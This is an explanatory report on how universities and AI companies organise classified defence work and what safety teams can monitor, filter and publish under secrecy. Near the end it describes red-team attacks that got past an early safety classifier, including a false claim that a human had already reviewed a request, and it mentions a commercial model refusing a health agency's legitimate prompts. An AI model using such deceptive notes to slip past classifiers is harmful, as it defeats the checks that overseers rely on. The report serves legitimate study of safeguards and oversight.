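Most of the classified research seems to have moved elsewhere. At Stanford, another electronics laboratory closed, and 25 of its staff went to SRI with $800,000 in contracts, while six more started their own businesses. These contracts came to less than half of the $2 million that no longer qualified under the guidelines, so some classified work may have ended or continued in unclassified form. SRI's own military contracts were much larger, at $28.7 million in 1969, and the sale did not require SRI to give up any of them.

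Draper's laboratory kept doing the work that had caused the dispute. In 1980, seven years after the separation, Wiltshire reported in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* that nuclear guidance systems dominated the laboratory's priorities. Draper Laboratory (1998) lists the US Navy's submarine-launched missiles among the laboratory's main achievements. MIT's ban on new weapons work had covered the laboratory only because MIT owned it, so the separation ended MIT's power to refuse such work as well as its responsibility for it.

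Draper Laboratory kept its ties to MIT. In 2002 it was supporting 50 to 60 MIT graduate students, each with one supervisor from the laboratory and one from the faculty, and several professors went there to read classified documents.

Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT kept, did not become a civilian institution either. A committee formed in 1986 examined funding from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to intercept ballistic missiles from space. According to MIT News, the committee found that the programme funded a small share of research on campus but a large share of Lincoln's.

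Conditions at Stanford and MIT changed a great deal. A third of the students in Stanford's electronics laboratories once needed security clearances. MIT's provost can approve classified research on campus, but never did between 1975 and 2002. MIT's *Holds and restrictions on thesis publication* still tells students not to begin thesis research on campus if they may be unable to publish it. These changes have benefited people who want to study and publish freely, and have lasted for half a century.

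Bans on classified research did not remove the Pentagon's interest in open research. Shortly after Stanford's ban, a group of its students examined about a hundred Pentagon contracts that remained at the university. Leslie recounts that the professors described their work as broad questions of basic science, while the officials managing the same contracts described narrower military uses. Both descriptions could be true of one project. The ban could not determine which of them guided the choice of research, because none of the work had to be secret.

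### The critics and the universities' reply

Many critics at the time thought the universities were rearranging the work to end an embarrassment. Student leaders at MIT called the Pounds panel's report a "smokescreen". *Chomsky on War Research at MIT*, a strongly partisan article, quotes Johnson's later description of the panel as a way to take "the steam out of the lab situation".

At Stanford, Bauer and Cleaver, who sat on the SRI committee and wrote a dissenting report, accused the majority of a "fixation" on legal and formal connections. They argued that SRI and the university were also tied together by the business leaders who ran both and by a shared dependence on companies and government. By 1968 Stanford was providing SRI with 53 consultants, and 14 of SRI's staff held teaching positions at the university. Selling SRI would change its legal owner but could leave most of these ties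 in place. Their account is openly political, and they treat almost every business connection as suspect. But their general point, that legal separation can leave other ties intact, also applies to an AI company's defence subsidiary.

Frederick Terman, the engineer who had built up Stanford's electronics research, defended classified research by arguing that academic freedom included the freedom to do secret work. He pointed out that Harvard banned such work but let its professors do it as consultants or through joint programmes with MIT, and wrote that some would call this hypocrisy and others expediency.

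In reply, the universities defended the separation. Stanford's trustees argued that moral restrictions would cripple a first-rate research institute, and that absorbing SRI would bring in applied contract research on a scale foreign to a university. Chan and colleagues gave MIT's fullest defence. They wrote that if classified research came back to campus, heads of department would need clearances to judge their own staff, foreign colleagues would become a separate class, and the government might classify a student's thesis halfway through. They thought that open research on campus served national security better in the long run, while Lincoln let MIT meet its duty of public service. Qualified outsiders were also useful because secret programmes tend to get worse when nobody independent examines them.

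This is a good answer to the fear that secrecy will damage teaching and research, but it does not answer critics who objected to the weapons, since a missile guidance system does the same thing whoever owns the laboratory. The argument about outside scrutiny also depends on the university being able to examine the work, which the Pentagon can prevent.

### A misconduct case at Lincoln

In May 2001, MIT professor Theodore Postol alleged that a government report on missile defence, classified Secret, was fraudulent. Five experts, two of them from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, had written the report, which assessed software from the contractor TRW that was supposed to tell warheads from other objects in space. *Report to the Provost* (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006) reconstructs how MIT tried to deal with the allegation.

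The vice president for research would normally have taken charge, but he was a Canadian citizen and could not get a clearance, so the provost did instead. Edward Crawley, a professor with the right clearance, spent months on a first inquiry. He did not find misconduct, but he listed six questions he could not resolve and recommended a full investigation. The provost then chose outside investigators who also had clearances.

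In May 2003 the Missile Defense Agency, the part of the Pentagon that had sponsored the report, refused to let them see the documents. It argued that their work was not "essential" to a classified contract, which is part of the test for need to know. It also told MIT that Crawley's own report contained classified information, and ordered the university to collect every copy.

The agency had some grounds for refusing. In a related lawsuit involving some of the same documents, the government had invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a court to protect national security. The agency added that Congress's auditors and the FBI had already cleared the report. MIT answered that neither had addressed the six questions, and the auditors had written that they could not vouch for the report's accuracy.

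The dispute took 33 months to settle. The Pentagon eventually agreed to investigate and appointed Brendan Godfrey, who directed the Air Force's office of scientific research. MIT secured the appointment of Norman Augustine as an outside adviser. He was a former chief executive of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin and had once sat on MIT's governing body. Godfrey submitted *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (2007) to a senior Pentagon official, who ruled that all six allegations were unsubstantiated. According to MIT News' *Department of Defense report finds no basis for research misconduct charges*, the provost then cleared the two researchers based on those findings.

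Nothing in the record suggests that this verdict was wrong. Canizares and colleagues thought the same combination of events was unlikely to recur, and MIT had handled a few other misconduct cases at Lincoln without difficulty. But this was the only MIT case the committee knew of that had required classified information, so MIT's access depended on the sponsor, and MIT lost control of the investigation. The committee hoped the settlement would help in future, because the Pentagon had in effect accepted that investigating misconduct is essential to MIT's contract. Even so, the investigator was a Pentagon employee, and the suspect research had been done for the Pentagon.

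## How do AI companies organise their classified work?

Anyone can look up Lincoln Laboratory's address, budget and staff numbers, even though MIT lost control of the investigation there. AI companies publish far less about their classified work. None of the four that signed the Pentagon's first large agreements for advanced AI has published how many of its employees hold clearances, whom those employees report to, or what barriers separate them from colleagues in open research. Outsiders have to rely on short company statements, a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government, and contract documents that journalists sued to get.

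On this evidence, none of the four has built anything like Lincoln. They seem to sell the Pentagon versions of models the public also uses, and some provide cleared staff to maintain them.

### The agreements of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop AI systems that carry out multi-step military tasks with little supervision.

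A ceiling is only the most the Pentagon might spend. The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to Anthropic, or 1% of the ceiling, according to the award notice copied in *HQ08832590014*, an entry in HigherGov's database of government contracts. That might pay a few senior AI engineers for a year. The sum alone gave the Pentagon very little leverage over a company of Anthropic's size, though the prospect of the other 99% may have given it more.

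The deals were "other transaction agreements", contracts that are exempt from most of the ordinary federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon's standard clause on releasing contract information therefore binds one of these companies only if its agreement includes that clause or a similar one.

In September 2026 The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described the terms in more detail. It drew on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. All four agreements provide for the Pentagon and the companies to share information with each other. The Pentagon may give the companies data sets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies advise the Pentagon on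 those plans and brief it on how their models perform and what future models may do. Their engineers and policy experts also join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google agreed to brief officials, in both classified and unclassified settings, on how US adversaries use AI.

One stated purpose of the mission briefings is "to inform development / release of technologies". The Pentagon's needs can therefore influence what a company builds and when it releases its products, including in its unclassified work. A researcher without a clearance might see a project gain or lose priority after a briefing and never learn why. The military test data could be very useful for safety research, because it would show how models handle realistic work, but the companies have not said whether their safety teams receive any of it.

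The agreements also include "risk forecasting", in which companies predict the dangers their next models may bring. The Pentagon reasons that the labs see new capabilities coming before anyone else and can help it avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far have had little evidence to support them, and that companies reporting on their own products have a conflict of interest.

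Both points seem right, since the people who know most about next year's model work for the company that hopes to sell it. If the safety team writes the forecasts, part of its research becomes a product for a customer who may be able to restrict who else reads it. If the government sales team writes them, the safety team may not know what the Pentagon has heard about the risks.

Some of the briefings and exercises listed in the contracts may never have happened, given how little money was committed at the start. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts.

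### Anthropic's separate models

Anthropic was the first of the four companies to have its models on the military's classified networks. US intelligence and defence agencies began using its Claude models in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's case against the government. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a line of models for national security customers. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems, where it was available through a partnership with Palantir.

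An analyst on one of these networks typically worked in Palantir's software, with Claude running inside it. Anthropic therefore supplied Palantir, which supplied the military, and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know, according to The Intercept.

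The government argued that Anthropic could access a deployed model and sabotage it, but later backed away from this claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic has no such access. This lack of access is good for the security of military systems, but it also means that Anthropic's safety researchers can't study or repair a fault in a deployed model unless the customer or a partner helps.

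Anthropic separates customers by whether they use Claude Gov or the commercial version of Claude, and government agencies don't automatically get Claude Gov. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

Anthropic does not appear to have set up a separate company for defence. The main company, Anthropic PBC, signed the July 2025 agreement, and the Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. If the main company holds that clearance, as the ruling suggests, the federal rules on clearing or excluding directors apply to Anthropic's board. A subsidiary might have spared most of the directors this, but the parent company would not have been told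 about the classified work.

Anthropic has a team for government customers, and its announcement of the 2025 award quoted a "Head of Public Sector". According to a court filing quoted by longform.social, some of its employees have clearances, which were still in place after the dispute with the Pentagon began. The filing also describes work with the Department of Energy in 2024 to evaluate a model in a Top Secret setting. Testing was therefore among Anthropic's earliest classified work, though the filing does not make clear whether the testers belonged to the safety team.

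Working through a partner also made Anthropic fairly easy to replace. After Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use in February 2026, the Pentagon kept Palantir's Maven system and changed the model inside it. By September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (reported by Vincent). The Pentagon would need many years to replace a laboratory like Lincoln, which has its own buildings and thousands of specialists.

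### OpenAI's cleared engineers and safety researchers

OpenAI stayed out of classified deployments until 2026 because, by its own account, its safeguards were not ready. On February 27 it signed an amendment that extended its 2025 agreement to classified networks. OpenAI describes the deployment as "cloud-only", meaning the model runs in data centres and not on drones or other equipment in the field. OpenAI runs the safety stack (the safety training, filters and monitoring in and around the model). The agreement does not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new agreement.

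Of the four companies, OpenAI has published the most about who does its classified work. It provides security-cleared "forward-deployed" engineers, who work with the customer to get the model running. The Intercept reported that the February amendment allows them to be sent to combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations, and to forces in a theatre of war. An engineer there would probably learn more about the model's faults in military use than anyone at OpenAI's offices. Most of that knowledge would have to stay within the classified work.

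OpenAI also promises to have cleared safety researchers "in the loop", a phrase it does not define. It might mean that a safety researcher approves every update before soldiers use it, or only that an engineer can call one when something goes wrong. OpenAI adds that the researchers will help to improve the systems over time, but it gives no number for them and no account of what they can stop. The amendment contains a section on "System Oversight" that may explain their role, but the government blacked out all of it before releasing the papers. (The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but these did not include the two companies' agreements for classified networks.)

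OpenAI may also have something like Claude Gov. According to Biddle, one task in its contract is the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". An earlier version of the contract defined these as models designed for national security. The same sentence included the phrase about minimal refusals, which OpenAI says it rejected. The February 27 version keeps the heading, but the government redacted the text beneath it, so it is unclear whether the military uses a distinct model or a version of ChatGPT with different settings.

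### Google and xAI

Google's arrangement involves less custom work. The company sells to government agencies through a public-sector subsidiary, but it offers classified customers the same models as businesses. In April 2026 a spokesperson said that an amended Pentagon contract provided access through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. The amendment included no custom work or model development, according to *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. The statement covers only the amendment, but Google had also agreed in 2025 to build prototypes for the Pentagon.

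An arrangement like this needs few cleared employees, so other staff face little pressure to join classified work. But it also removes the choice a separate unit gives researchers to stay out of defence work. A researcher who makes Google's commercial models better at reasoning also improves what the military gets. Hundreds of Google's AI researchers signed a letter against the deal, but none of them could keep their work out of it simply by refusing to join a defence team.

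xAI has disclosed the least. It became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, in early February 2026, and later that month it reached a deal to put its Grok model on classified systems. A letter to the defence secretary from the US senator Elizabeth Warren, Warren (2026), mentions both events and asks how the February terms differ from later ones.

*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the supplier of Grok on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, is now "Starshield AI". Starshield is SpaceX's brand for government and military services. An AI company that wants to keep defence work at a distance usually puts it in a subsidiary. At SpaceX, the AI developer has instead joined a much larger company that was already a major defence contractor. Even if Grok's developers never see classified information, their executives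 also have military contracts for rockets and satellites to protect.

### The companies that signed in May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced AI deals for its classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection. It added a deal with Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense (2026)). The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and covers networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for cloud systems that hold classified data.

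Little may have changed for some of the signatories. OpenAI confirmed that its agreement was the one it had already announced, and Amazon and Microsoft have worked with the military on classified systems for years. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), an Associated Press report, also cited a person familiar with one company's agreement who said it called for human oversight when the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The person did not name the company.

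Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle build AI models, but they also supply the computing that other companies' models run on, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. If a lab's model runs in another company's classified cloud, the cloud company can supply the guarded buildings, approved network and cleared technicians, so the lab needs to build much less of its own classified operation. This arrangement also puts another organisation between the lab's safety researchers and the people who use the model.

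Nvidia and Reflection were new to classified work. Nvidia offers its open Nemotron models, which customers can inspect and modify. Reflection, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, also works on open models but had not yet released one when it signed. With an open model, the Pentagon can install and modify the model itself. The developer might need no cleared staff and might never find out what the military has done to it.

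### What each company has separated

The table compares the four companies from the 2025 agreements on the six possible boundaries. "Not disclosed" means the company has published no clear account. The Anthropic column describes the company's position before the Pentagon began to replace Claude.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Apparently shared: the main company signed in 2025 | Its published terms name no separate entity | A public-sector subsidiary sells to government | Part of SpaceX, which signed in May 2026 |
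| Site | 2025 work planned mainly for the Washington area; classified sites not disclosed | Engineers may work at military headquarters; other sites not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Computer network | Split: Claude Gov ran on partners' platforms, out of Anthropic's sight | Split: a classified cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety stack | Split: API access for classified work, some of it on Google's infrastructure | Split: Grok is on classified networks; xAI's own access is not disclosed |
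| Staff | Some have clearances; numbers and other duties not disclosed | Cleared engineers and safety researchers; numbers and other duties not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Money | Share of safety budget from defence not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Governing body | No separate body disclosed | No separate body disclosed | Not disclosed | No separate body disclosed; SpaceX owns xAI |

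Network separation is the best documented part, and the law would require it whatever the companies wanted. Very little is public about money and governing bodies, which have more effect on whether a safety team can resist a customer. A company might have no formal barrier between its defence income and its safety budget, or it might have a good one that it has never described.

Security can justify some of this silence. A list of cleared employees or the address of a classified office would help foreign spies. But a company would give them little help by publishing how many of its safety researchers have clearances, who sets their pay, and whether their manager also has to win defence contracts.

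In July 2026 Senator Warren complained that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no details of the May agreements beyond the general permission for lawful use. She asked for the full terms of each company's agreement, any differences between the agreements, and an account of how the Pentagon tests competing models for accuracy.

### Training on classified data

Under existing arrangements, both sides of a company can share one base model, the general model from which the company makes its products. The company trains the model on the open side and sends a copy to the classified network, where an analyst can give it a secret report to summarise. The report affects the summary, but it does not change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, so the classified copy is still much the same as the model that the company's safety team tested.

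The Pentagon's plan to train copies of the models on secret material in accredited data centres would change this, because each copy's parameters would store patterns and facts from surveillance reports or battlefield assessments. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon intended to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed. Earlier contracts had allowed training on classified data only for older computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images.

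Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so the government would probably have to treat any copy trained on classified data as classified. The company could send new versions in but could not take the trained copy out. Need-to-know rules would also be harder to apply, because a model trained on a thousand documents may reveal something from one that the analyst using it has no right to see. The Pentagon could limit this by training a separate copy for each group of users, though every extra copy would need its own testing.

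Suppose Brackley, the invented lab, sends a copy of its model to such a data centre in March. By May the copy has learned from thousands of Secret intelligence reports. In June, Brackley's open safety team finds that the original model sounds too confident when a user demands a yes-or-no answer, and corrects the fault with further training. The public version improves within a week, but the classified copy still has the fault.

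Brackley can then send in the corrected model and have the data centre repeat the training on the secret reports. That takes computing time, and the repeated training may partly undo the correction. Alternatively, its two cleared safety researchers can try to correct the classified copy directly, if the contract gives them a need to know. They would have to work without most of their colleagues, and possibly without seeing the reports, which company staff would see only in rare cases.

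Faults that first appear in the classified copy are even harder to deal with. If training on the secret reports has led the model to treat every crowd near a military base as a threat, the open team cannot reproduce the problem, because its own version was not trained on those reports. Brackley could send a set of safety tests with the model and ask for the scores. Officials might release a simple pass rate, but a useful explanation of a failure would often reveal something about the reports. The open team could keep publishing accurate research about the base model while the military's version behaved less and less like it.

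Google would need new terms for model development, because its amendment excludes it. The word "refinement" in OpenAI's contract could cover further training, but the redactions hide what it involves. The Pentagon may not need the developer's help with open models.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly confirmed that the training has begun. An equipment shortage may be part of the reason. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that important national security agencies were short of Grace Blackwell chips, Nvidia's advanced AI processors. Agencies could do some work on unclassified networks instead, although former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets. Training on classified data can't be moved to those networks, because the data has to stay inside an approved facility.

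## What can safety researchers see, change and publish once secrets are involved?

Safety researchers at an AI company learn much about a model's faults by watching people use it. On a classified network, the government decides who may watch, so the company can lose the ability to notice faults, correct them or tell anyone about them. Other safety research needs government secrets from the start. A company that wants to stop its chatbot from helping someone build a nuclear bomb must know which details would help, and most people who know are forbidden to say.

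### How a safety stack changes on a classified network

Suppose someone asks a public chatbot how to grow anthrax. A classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into categories, may score the question before it reaches the model. The company has trained the model to refuse such questions, but if it answers anyway, another classifier may block the answer. The service logs conversations. When a classifier flags one, other software or an employee reviews it in context, and the company can suspend the account. Its researchers later review the flagged conversations to find what the classifiers missed or wrongly flagged, and then retrain the classifiers.

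Most of these parts can also run on a classified network. The main loss is in what comes back to the researchers.

| Part of the safety stack | On a public service | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The company can revise them with each new version | They travel with the model, because they are part of its parameters |
| Classifiers | The company runs them and sees the scores | They can run there too, but the scores stay on the network |
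| Logs | Company staff can read flagged conversations, within privacy limits | Only cleared people with a need to know can read them |
| Updates | The company can release a fix when it is ready | A fix has to pass the network's security controls and may need a new authorisation |
| Cutting off a user | The company can suspend the account | The customer controls the accounts, unless the contract gives the company that power |

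Anthropic got almost no information back, because it has no access to Claude once the model is on the military's classified networks. The company described this lack of access in an April 2026 filing to a federal appeals court, according to Newsday (2026), and Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that it also denied having any "kill switch". Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon can test the model before deploying it.

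The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave a different account in *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026), which draws partly on private sources. He writes that Claude Gov came with trained refusals, classifiers that could block or flag requests, and Anthropic engineers who could monitor queries. Both accounts could be true if cleared engineers saw some queries at the customer's site while the company's own offices had no access.

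### Who can change the filters

OpenAI describes much stronger terms. It says it keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", runs and updates the classifiers itself, and has not given the Pentagon models without safety training. OpenAI also says this set-up lets it verify independently that the Pentagon does not use its models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. If this is true in practice, some of OpenAI's cleared staff can see things that Anthropic told the court it could not see.

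However, a classifier can't always verify that a request is lawful. An analyst might paste in 400 phone records and ask which of the people met most often. The same text could come from a lawful investigation of a foreign spy ring or from illegal surveillance of Americans. The classifier has no access to the legal authority behind the request and may not be able to tell the nationality of the people in the records.

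OpenAI's argument about weapons has a similar weakness. The company says its cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* objected that a drone could get its targeting decisions from a model on a distant server. A safety stack can probably catch crude misuse, but it will miss a lot of misuse that depends on who is asking and why.

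The limits of OpenAI's discretion are also unclear. The agreement lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols". If a classifier blocked a lawful request, the Pentagon could object that OpenAI had agreed to allow it, and OpenAI could reply that the classifier was one of those protocols. The passages of the contract that OpenAI has published include no clause on the safety stack, so outsiders can't tell who would win. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but that would be a drastic response to a dispute over a classifier.

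Google accepted weaker terms in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, which summarised a report by The Information. Under the contract, Google must help the government adjust its safety filters on request and has no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". The contract includes wording that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thought this meant such uses were unwelcome but would not breach the contract.

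Labs can have legitimate reasons to adjust a filter. One designed for the public might block an army doctor who asks about nerve agents, or a bomb disposal team that wants to know how a fuse works. Any lab with customers like these will probably have to loosen some safeguards. Anthropic also changed some of its usage restrictions for the Pentagon.

The two companies' terms differ mainly in who makes the final decision about changes. At OpenAI, by its own account, a safety researcher who thinks a change is dangerous can try to persuade the company to refuse it. At Google, as the terms were reported, the company has already promised to make the change the researcher would be objecting to. The clause about vetoes covers only the government's operations, so it doesn't stop Google's researchers from studying the company's models or publishing what they find. But researchers without clearances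 may never learn how the filters on the classified version are set, in which case they can't study the combination of model and filters that the military uses.

Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI chose which parts of its contract to publish, and The Information's account of Google's filter terms comes from an unnamed person familiar with the contract.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

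The Pentagon's request that OpenAI supply models with "minimal refusal rates" would be a good test of the company's discretion if outsiders could establish what OpenAI signed. The phrase appears in version P00003 of the contract, which the government released to The Intercept. OpenAI told The Intercept that this was an earlier draft from the Pentagon. The company says it rejected the language, the Pentagon agreed to remove it, and OpenAI has never agreed to any such requirement. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft and denies that the two sides agreed to the phrase.

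Several facts count against that explanation. The Intercept asked the Pentagon for only final, executed documents and no drafts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version.

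The lawyer withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, saying the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, an official in the Pentagon's research office, then suggested there had been some confusion between the released records and the executed contract. A Pentagon representative later said the phrase was in no active contract, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI*.

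A mix-up is quite possible. Two texts could carry the same number if the parties revised one before signing, and an official could have released the wrong file. But the Pentagon's statement about active contracts would also be true if the clause had been in force for three weeks before the February 27 amendment replaced it. Only the two sides' denials that they ever agreed to the clause rule that out. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the signed P00003, with the Pentagon's permission if necessary, but it has not released the full contract.

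The meaning of the phrase is uncertain too. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, took it to mean a model with few or no safeguards. It could also mean a model that makes fewer mistaken refusals, which safety researchers would welcome. Such a model might answer nearly every lawful question about logistics and still refuse to help with a war crime. An outsider would need to know which requests the rate covered to choose between these readings, but the government blacked out most of the surrounding text.

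Neither side denies that the Pentagon asked. OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed contract language on how often the company's models should refuse, and that it had to negotiate to remove that language. A safety team in that position needs to learn about such wording in time to object, and it needs sales and legal colleagues who are willing to delay a contract over a few words.

### Which models do the published rules and tests cover?

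AI companies usually publish safety test results with a major new model, often in a document called a system card. Outside researchers can repeat some of the tests on the public version. How far the results apply to the military's version depends on what the company has changed.

Google says its classified customers get the same models as businesses. If so, published results on the refusals trained into the model should largely carry over, although results that depend on the filters may not. The "mission models" in OpenAI's redacted contract may or may not differ from the public ones. Anthropic's classified model is certainly different, since the company's complaint against the government, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, describes "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". Fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose,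 and it can change when a model refuses.

Anthropic also has a constitution for Claude, a long document that describes how the model should behave and why, which the company uses in training. It published a new version in January 2026 for its general-access models. Claude Gov is available only to national security customers, so on a plain reading the constitution does not cover it. (The Pentagon had by then been using Claude Gov for about ten months.)

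The constitution can't serve as a public standard for Claude Gov, because the model is outside its scope. A reader can't learn from it whether Claude Gov would help to track peaceful protesters, for example. Claude Gov may still have the same values as Anthropic's public models. Mowshowitz reported that it was not a "helpful only" model, the industry's term for one that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic may well have used much of the same training for both.

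The complaint also states that Anthropic has never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, both of which it had always prohibited. This is reasonable while the customer accepts the prohibition, since a company has little reason to test a product for uses it forbids. Once the customer rejects the prohibition, Anthropic could say that it lacks confidence in Claude for such work, but its safety team has no test results, such as an error rate, to show how badly the model would do.

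The military may have better evidence. The Pentagon directive that OpenAI's contract cites requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions before AI is deployed in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The results are likely to be classified because they would reveal when a weapon fails, so most of the researchers who trained the model could not learn from them.

### A nuclear safeguard built with secret knowledge

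Secrecy did less damage when Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. They wanted to detect people using Claude to develop a nuclear weapon without flagging students, doctors and engineers. Much of the physics is the same for reactors and bombs, and Anthropic could not tell on its own which questions were dangerous because the most important details are classified.

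The partnership began in 2024. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment, which means that they deliberately tried to get dangerous help from them. The agency did not then simply hand over everything it had learned. Anthropic received a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation may be about developing weapons rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team. (The list may still have been classified, since some of the company's employees have clearances.)

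Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier. Neither side could show the other its best evidence of whether the classifier worked, because Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets. So Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. It ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then made corrections, and the two sides repeated the process.

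In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The perfect score on harmless prompts is encouraging but doesn't establish very much. All the mistakes were missed harmful prompts, so 5.2% of the harmful prompts must equal 3.8% of all the prompts, which means about 73% of the prompts were harmful (0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73). If there were 300 prompts, around 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them nearly half the time (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). On a service with 100,000 harmless nuclear conversations a month, that classifier would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

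The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who had not been told it was running. Anthropic learned this by examining the flagged conversations, which it can't do with Claude Gov.

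The arrangement gave Anthropic's researchers considerable independence. They could publish how they built the classifier and how well it performed, even though they could not see all the evidence behind the indicators. They also shared a goal with the NNSA, which helped. The people being monitored were members of the public who might misuse Claude, so no result was likely to embarrass the NNSA. The method might therefore not transfer to a study of how the Pentagon itself uses a model.

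Outsiders can read the method and the results, but they can't check whether the indicators are right. If the NNSA left out the most revealing indicator because it was too secret to share, the classifier might miss the conversations that matter most. The tests might not reveal this, because Anthropic generated the test prompts from examples the agency had been willing to release. Only someone who knew the missing indicator could discover the gap. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Their results would be only a partial check, because every company would depend on the same agency for its indicators.

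### Government evaluators in Britain and the United States

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced AI models with help from security agencies and have published some of what they find. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, but "CAISI" here refers to it under both names.

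Companies give government testers access that few outside researchers get. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave both bodies early versions of its classifiers, internal documents on known weaknesses, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. Anthropic also supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could find an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to get past the defences.

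The testers got a harmful request past an early classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. Another attack disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of fixing one fault. Anthropic later published general descriptions of these attacks. Outsiders can try similar attacks on the public model, but they have to take Anthropic's word that the repairs work.

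The British institute had about 100 staff in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing before the company made it public. It published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

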